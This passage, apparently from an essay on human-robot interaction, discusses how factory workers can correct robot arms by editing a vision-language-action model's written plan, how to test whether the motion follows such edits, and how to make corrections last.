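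Habibian and colleagues note that research on interfaces and robot learning has mostly proceeded separately, so few displays were designed for this job. In their case study, people taught a robot arm by guiding it, while signals to more than one sense conveyed what it was learning. The results supported the idea that such feedback improves the interaction for both the person and the robot. The study tested a combined system, so it is less useful for choosing between a sleeve and a headset.

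### Correcting a written plan

Some vision-language-action models write out a plan, the current step and the next movement before they act. Researchers call this embodied chain-of-thought. The worker can then correct the text instead of correcting the arm's movement. If the plan is "carry the bearing to the tray", they can add "around the wet patch".

This would avoid much of the trouble with pushes. The sentence gives the reason for the detour, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from a change in height. The robot also doesn't need a prewritten list of features, as long as the model can recognise a wet patch through its camera. The worker can say the sentence with both hands on the pump.

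Editing a robot's written plan corrects the robot only if the text controls the motion, as it seemed to in the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 but not in DeepThinkVLA. A worker who edited DeepThinkVLA's plan would see the new sentence on the screen and could reasonably believe that the arm would follow it. That is worse than being unable to edit the plan, because the worker might then put a hand where, according to the text, the arm wouldn't go.

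Designers can test whether the robot follows corrections before anyone relies on them. With the gripper empty and nobody in reach, they can change "left" to "right" in the plan and check that the arm goes right. They can then repeat the test for each kind of correction that workers are likely to make, because a model may follow an edit about which part to fetch but ignore one about how to carry it. Where the motion doesn't follow the text, a separate check could help. Wu and colleagues used one to choose the commands whose simulated outcome best matched the plan. With such a check, the corrected sentence would affect the choice of commands even if the policy ignored it.

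An edit also changes only the current plan. The network that wrote "carry the bearing to the tray" is unchanged and will probably write it again for the next bearing. To make the correction last, the robot has to store it and read it before each new plan, or its developers have to include it in further training. Storing it is quicker and lets the worker see and delete old instructions, such as "go round the wet patch" once the bench is dry. Further training could extend the lesson to other spills, but the worker would again have no direct way to see what the network had learned from it.
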